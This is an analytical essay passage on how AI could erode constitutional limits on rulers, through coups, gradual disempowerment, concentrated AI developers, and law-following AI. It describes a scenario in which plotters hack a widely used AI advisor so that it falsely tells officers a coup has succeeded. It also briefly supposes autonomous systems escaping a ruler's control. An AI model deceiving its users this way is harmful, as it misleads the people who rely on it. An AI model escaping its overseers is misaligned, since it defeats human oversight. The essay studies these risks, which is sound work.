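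AI could also help a coup by changing what human soldiers expect of each other. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers take advice from the same AI system. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Each officer then stands aside because he thinks the others have. Without replacing anyone, the plotters have taken control of the "presumed opinion of others" on which Hume thought a tyrant's power rested.

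Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls people's reluctance to carry out criminal orders an implicit guardrail. Fisher's claim that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even if ordered to, is too optimistic. Soldiers fired on civilians in Gwangju in 1980, and the Iranian authorities found enough people willing to kill thousands of protesters in January 2026. Replacing soldiers with robots would make the most difference in countries where soldiers would refuse such orders, which probably include most established democracies.

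### One defeat or many

A movement that loses once can sometimes try again. South Korea's army crushed the Gwangju uprising, but in June 1987 far larger crowds protested across the country and the government conceded direct presidential elections. The payoffs in the table of farmers and merchants can illustrate how much this second chance matters, but they come from a laboratory game and do not estimate any real government's chances of survival.

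The ruler gets 6 in each period if he respects the limits and 12 if he wrongs both groups and gets away with it. Suppose the groups always challenge him together, and a challenge succeeds with probability *p*. A successful challenge removes him for good, and he gets nothing from then on.

Suppose first that a failed challenge ends resistance forever, perhaps because the ruler uses his victory to replace his remaining soldiers with machines. If he transgresses, he gets either 12 in every period or nothing in every period. Respecting the limits pays only if

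6 ≥ 12(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 1/2.

Now suppose that the groups recover from a defeat, and that the ruler goes back to respecting the limits because he expects them to fight again. Winning then gives him 12 once and 6 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, respecting the limits pays if

6/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − *p*)(12 + 6δ/(1 − δ)), which means *p* ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

When δ is 0.9, *p* need only be about 0.09.

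The two thresholds differ because the ruler has much less to gain in the second case. With δ at 0.9, respecting the limits forever is worth 60 to him. Winning a final battle is worth 120, so he risks 60 to gain another 60, but winning a battle that settles nothing is worth 66, a gain of only 6 for the same risk. If he transgressed in every period anyway, with a 1 in 11 chance of losing each time, he would have only about a 39 per cent chance of surviving ten challenges.

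The citizens would have good reason to keep challenging the ruler even if most challenges fail. Each group loses 1 from a challenge. If giving up would mean living under an unrestrained ruler from then on, each group would lose 6 in every later period, which is equivalent to losing 54 today.

Many real defeats fall between these cases, because they damage a movement but may not destroy it. If a failed challenge ends resistance for good with probability *k*, the ruler respects the limits when *p* is at least 1 − 1/(2 − δ(1 − *k*)). The table uses a δ of 0.9.

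| Chance that a failed challenge ends resistance for good | Chance of success needed to restrain the ruler |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 50% |

A constitution could therefore fail even if AI did not help the ruler win the first confrontation. Suppose a challenge to the ruler has a 30 per cent chance of success. That is enough to restrain a ruler whose victory would probably be temporary, but not one who could automate his police the following year. Forethought expects a successful plotter to do something like this, replacing even his closest allies with machines and perhaps staying in power indefinitely.

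### Governments that live on AI's earnings

People could lose their hold on a government without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which AI takes over more and more work and people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. They argue that governments serve people partly because people vote and protest, and partly because governments depend on them to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and administer the law. They think this dependence may matter more than voting and protest, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a state without it.

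Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push governments to replace people with AI. A government that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind rivals that automated, just as a company would. Wages and other payments for work make up around 60 per cent of the American economy. If AI did most of that work, the government could tax AI companies' profits instead, and would have much less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and carry them out, and protest would do the government less harm.

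This would be harder to resist than a coup because the ruler might never violate the constitution. A tax office, for example, can replace its clerks with AI without breaking any constitutional clause. Citizens watching for a signal to act would see thousands of lawful decisions, many of which improved public services. Madison worried about "gradual & well-timed advances," but he meant advances that exceeded constitutional limits.

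Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can live on oil revenue and need less from taxpayers. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have still spent heavily on public jobs, health care and subsidies. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong to include them with Venezuela among states where it claims most people live in abject poverty because their rulers do not need them. People in Saudi Arabia and Oman lack political power more than money. A government funded by AI might also treat its citizens generously, but they could do little if it stopped.

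Norway was already a democracy when it discovered a major oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. Because its citizens already controlled the government, they also controlled the oil revenue. This supports the proposal in *Position* to pass tax laws before governments lose their reason to care about workers. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as nurses, engineers and police officers, so we can learn little from its experience about a state that has automated all those jobs.

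The forecast also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress paused for a long time while people still did half the work, workers would keep a good deal of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require sudden progress, but it does require enough progress for machines to outcompete people at nearly everything.

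### Whether democracy followed the rifle

If people lose political power when rulers stop needing them, they should have gained it when rulers needed them more. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, argues that expensive armoured horsemen favoured aristocracies, while guns gave ordinary men military value and, with it, political power. The author fears that drones and robots will take both away. Hariri and Wingender note in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023* that the sociologist Stanislav Andreski made a related argument decades ago. He thought cheap rifles had made mass conscription possible, which encouraged governments to grant political rights.

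Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the link between conscription and the vote with records beginning in 1817. In countries where some men still could not vote, they found 47 cases of governments extending the vote to more social classes. Without conscription, the estimated chance of such an extension in a given year was about 1.5 per cent, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime.

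The result suggests that men gained the vote when their governments were asking them to risk their lives. It gives less support to the idea that rulers gave in to armed men for fear of revolution. Revolution should be most likely just after a war, when soldiers are coming home, but Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription made a transition to democracy more likely then. Conscription also didn't help to explain when women gained the vote in their own right.

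Conscription did not protect democracies from coups either. Conscripts helped carry out Chile's 1973 coup, although others in France refused to join officers who tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s. Ingesson and colleagues think that soldiers in a well-run army find it difficult to coordinate a refusal, and that the attitude of professional officers matters more. If they are right, replacing officers with robots would matter more than replacing ordinary soldiers, who are a weaker check than Fisher supposes.

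The rifle theory also has trouble explaining when democracy spread. Commenters on the essay asked why democracy did not appear around 1500, when guns and pikes were already defeating knights. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), a study of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. Yet dozens of countries became democracies between the 1970s and the 1990s, and countries that abolished conscription did not take the vote away from the men they no longer called up.

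Research on repression provides better evidence that weapons matter. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender 2023) traced the spread of 29 military technologies between 1820 and 2010 and found that they reached most countries faster than economic development did. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, by the same researchers, reports that autocracies with more advanced weapons than the typical autocracy were half as likely to become democracies as less well-armed ones at the same income. Resistance to the government made democracy more likely only where military technology had not outpaced economic development.

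In terms of the earlier calculation, modern weapons seem to have lowered *p*, but not to zero, because tanks and aircraft still need crews and the crews can change sides. Robots could replace those crews and remove this limit on how far *p* can fall. However, the study is about how autocracies become democracies, and a country with established courts and parties may be harder to turn into an autocracy than its weapons alone would suggest.

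von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a paper for a conference on safe and ethical AI, reviewed a wider range of explanations for democracy. Rulers needed soldiers, but they also needed taxes to pay for wars and educated workers to make their economies grow. Democracies then survived partly because they innovated more, fought more effectively and handled information better than centralised states such as the Soviet Union. AI could weaken each of these advantages. It might let an autocrat process enough information to run a centralised state well, and give him reliable weapons without a motivated army.

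Von Knebel thinks the greatest threats to democracy are the automation of work and the inequality it may cause, with military automation contributing. This would explain why democracy survived the end of the mass army, since governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers. Von Knebel is less convincing in playing down rulers' fear of revolt. Part of the evidence is that countries with many privately owned guns are no more democratic than others, but crowds have often won because soldiers would not shoot, which has little to do with how many guns the crowd has. Von Knebel also accepts that modern democracy is too recent to offer many cases to learn from.

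The history gives fairly good reason to think that people win rights more easily when rulers need their cooperation. There is much less evidence on whether people lose those rights when the need ends, because no government has yet been able to do without its people altogether.

Some of the essay's commenters doubt that machines could make this possible. They argue that however many robots an occupier has, insurgents can keep him from profiting from a country unless he wins over its people. The reply is that a ruler who wants only mines and data centres could guard those, or could kill or drive out anybody who threatened them. Who is right then depends on how much violence he is willing to use, and Iran's example suggests that it may be a great deal.

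### Rival holders of AI

A ruler who no longer needs the public may still need other powerful people. Barons with their own castles and soldiers could check medieval kings, and Forethought hopes that people with access to strong AI could check one another in a similar way. It recommends sharing AI's capabilities among companies, legislatures, courts and outside auditors, and buying military systems from several independent suppliers.

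A handful of AI companies should find it easier to act together than millions of citizens would, because they can meet and will notice at once if one of them defects. But they also compete for contracts, so a ruler can punish one and reward another. Some American law firms similarly tried to win clients from a firm that President Trump had targeted. A government that needs only one AI supplier can also replace a company that refuses to cooperate.

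Using several suppliers for an army's robots can make it more likely that at least one unit will obey an unlawful order. Imagine ten robot units, each with a 10 per cent chance of obeying. If they all run the same software, they will all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all ten obey is 10 per cent. If they run on ten unrelated systems, that chance is practically nil, but the chance that at least one obeys rises to 65 per cent. Variety therefore gives excellent protection against a ruler who needs the whole army, but if a single unit is enough to seize the parliament building, variety helps only if the other nine would step in to stop it.

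The number of rival AI developers may also shrink. Forethought expects the rising cost of training AI to drive out smaller companies, and thinks a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead of the others. A government might merge the leading projects to protect their secrets. Any of these changes could leave a country with one dominant AI developer, with power much like a ruler's.

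Even a stable balance among rivals might not protect anyone else. Like the captains in Myerson's court, AI companies would have most reason to defend their own share of power. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the peasant gets protection only if the other buyers might need his help.

In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) proposes giving more people a share in the technology. Public libraries, union branches, tribal nations and other local bodies would run small AI systems under their own rules, beginning with 100 to 150 institutions at a cost of $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. This could help them organise and would make them less dependent on a few companies. Local AI systems could not stop robot soldiers, though, so the plan is more useful against slow disempowerment than against a coup.

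### The people who keep AI running

An automated government would still depend on the people who build its AI, supply the chips and keep the electricity on. They could become the new key supporters, whose cooperation the ruler needs to stay in power. Von Knebel notes that the supply of skilled people still limits AI development, and that countries compete to recruit them.

Their leverage has limits. A ruler can treat a few thousand engineers very well while neglecting millions of other people. A refusal by suppliers may also take effect slowly. Soldiers can defeat a coup the same night by staying in their barracks, but chips already installed keep working after a foreign company stops selling new ones. AI may eventually do the engineers' jobs as well. This particularly worries Forethought, because a company whose AI develops its own successors has fewer employees who could object or warn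 the public.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that rulers may also come to depend on the automated systems that determine what they hear. Its example is the system that Australia used to demand repayment of welfare debts. The system's calculations stood unless poor people could prove them wrong, so ministers heard too little about the harm until it became a national scandal. *The Chancellor Trap* suggests that the complaints would have overwhelmed human officials much earlier. A ruler in this position is weaker than he looks, but his weakness helps whoever controls the system rather than the people who are complaining.

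*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because such states govern by threatening punishment and cannot punish a machine. Autonomous systems may break the law or undermine the regime, while automation leaves large numbers of citizens unemployed and angry. Both dangers could discourage a ruler from automating too quickly. But there is no particular reason to expect a machine that escapes his control to restore the constitution, and the anger of the unemployed restrains him only if they can still act on it.

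### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

AI systems might protect a constitution directly if their makers trained them to refuse unconstitutional orders. In 2025 the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues proposed "law-following AI", which would serve its users only within the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that they contrast it with "AI henchmen", which follow instructions, legal or not, and which many customers might prefer. Under the proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI systems without giving them the rights of a person, and the people directing them would also remain liable.

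Law-following robots could be better guardians than human soldiers in one respect, because they would not need to coordinate. Unlike Hume's guards, who watched one another, a robot trained to refuse illegal orders would do so whatever the other robots did.

The robots would still have to recognise an unlawful order. President Yoon could cite a formal proclamation of martial law, and a robot at the National Assembly's gates would have had only minutes to judge it, though the constitution's exemption for the Assembly would have helped. Forethought raises a harder case, in which a president and a court contradict each other about the law, and adds that a leader could use AI to write a legal justification designed to persuade the robots.

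A further difficulty is that many offences depend on what a person intended, which is hard to apply to software, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out. The paper adds that actions that are harmless when people take them may do great damage when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or in enormous numbers. A ruler with enough votes can also change the law that AI systems follow. For example, robots that followed Hungarian law in 2012 would have followed the constitution that Viktor Orbán's government had just written.

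Training is also less reliable than writing a rule into ordinary software. *The Law-Following AI Framework* notes that modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so their designers cannot simply make lawbreaking impossible. Even if training worked perfectly, someone would have to keep the systems law-following. Whoever can retrain them can remove their refusal to break the law, and would then be as unbound as Hobbes's sovereign.

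### A company's constitution for its AI

This problem already arises on a smaller scale. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a "constitution" describing the values and behaviour it wants from its AI model, Claude. The company wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

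In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall praises the document's thoughtfulness but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time. Hall compares the company to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, who favoured religious tolerance and abolished torture but left no institution that could hold his successors to his principles. Hall contrasts Prussia with England after 1688, where Parliament's control of money gave the Crown a reason to keep its promises.

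As a first step, Hall suggests an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to Anthropic's safety tests and internal discussions. The board could delay the release of a model by 90 days, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. To avoid falling behind its main rivals, Anthropic could promise to accept such a board once they did the same. Hall says the enforcing body need not be part of the government, and cites the Oversight Board that Facebook (now Meta) set up in 2020 to review its decisions about what users may post.

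Stanger draws the opposite lesson from Meta's Oversight Board, concluding that such a board has only the powers its company gives it, and keeps them only while the company allows. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned Meta's fact-checking and rewrote its rules on speech without consulting the board.

Hall is right that publishing good intentions does not bind a company, but an outside board would not be enough either. Like a supreme court, a board depends on other people being willing to act when it is ignored. Employees could leave or refuse to work, customers could cancel contracts, and courts could enforce them. The published document may help these people more than Hall allows. If Anthropic deleted the passage about illegitimate power, its engineers would all see the change and know that their colleagues had seen it too. Whether they could then hold the company to its commitment would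 depend partly on whether it still needed them.

A government could also pressure the company. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes these documents as a possible way for governments to intervene in the values companies give their models. A ruler might find it simpler to have one document rewritten than to win over thousands of officers.

Anthropic's constitution does not fully cover the uses that matter most here. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that it applies to the company's general-access models, and that Anthropic told *Time* magazine that models for the American military would not necessarily be trained the same way. When the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026, Anthropic relied on its contract and refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department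 then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company, and Anthropic sued.

The government was asking for lawful uses, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company's executives decide how an army uses its tools. So this was not a clear case of a company defending the constitution against a ruler. Abiri gives Anthropic credit for resisting but thinks legislatures and treaties should settle such questions.

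### Writing the rules first

Governments may automate slowly enough for citizens to write rules while rulers still need their cooperation. Soldiers, officials and judges could then defend those rules, which would be much harder once machines had replaced them. Forethought adds that powerful people have their own reason to agree to the rules early, because none of them yet knows who will be in a position to seize power.

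The record so far is mixed. Kolt recalls that the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni long ago predicted society would reject autonomous AI agents unless their makers had a credible way to make them safe. Society has not rejected them. During the American strikes on Iran in early 2026, the military used Claude through a system called Maven to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. According to Abiri, the military kept using Claude this way after the government banned it, because the software was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly.

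These uses still depended on people. Claude helped officers choose targets, but the officers could refuse an order. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce armies' need for people before replacing them entirely, which leaves some time to settle the rules for AI. But the Iran case suggests that a government can come to depend on AI before anyone has done so.

The most useful early rules would be ones that people could see being broken. Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that several officials should have to approve orders to such systems. A rule requiring two named officials to approve any deployment of armed robots inside the country would be fairly easy to check. Forethought also recommends a rule against "partisan" use of government AI, but people would disagree much more about whether someone had broken it. Fisher would give legislatures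 and courts their own AI so that they could keep up with an automated executive, because passing laws achieves little if nobody can inspect what the executive's AI is doing.

Citizens cannot coordinate to enforce rules they cannot see. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most powerful models. Stanger reports that officials privately shared the detailed framework with a handful of companies in August and did not plan to publish it, and that the process for deciding which models it covers is classified. Both sides may keep to the agreement, but citizens would have no way to tell if either broke it.
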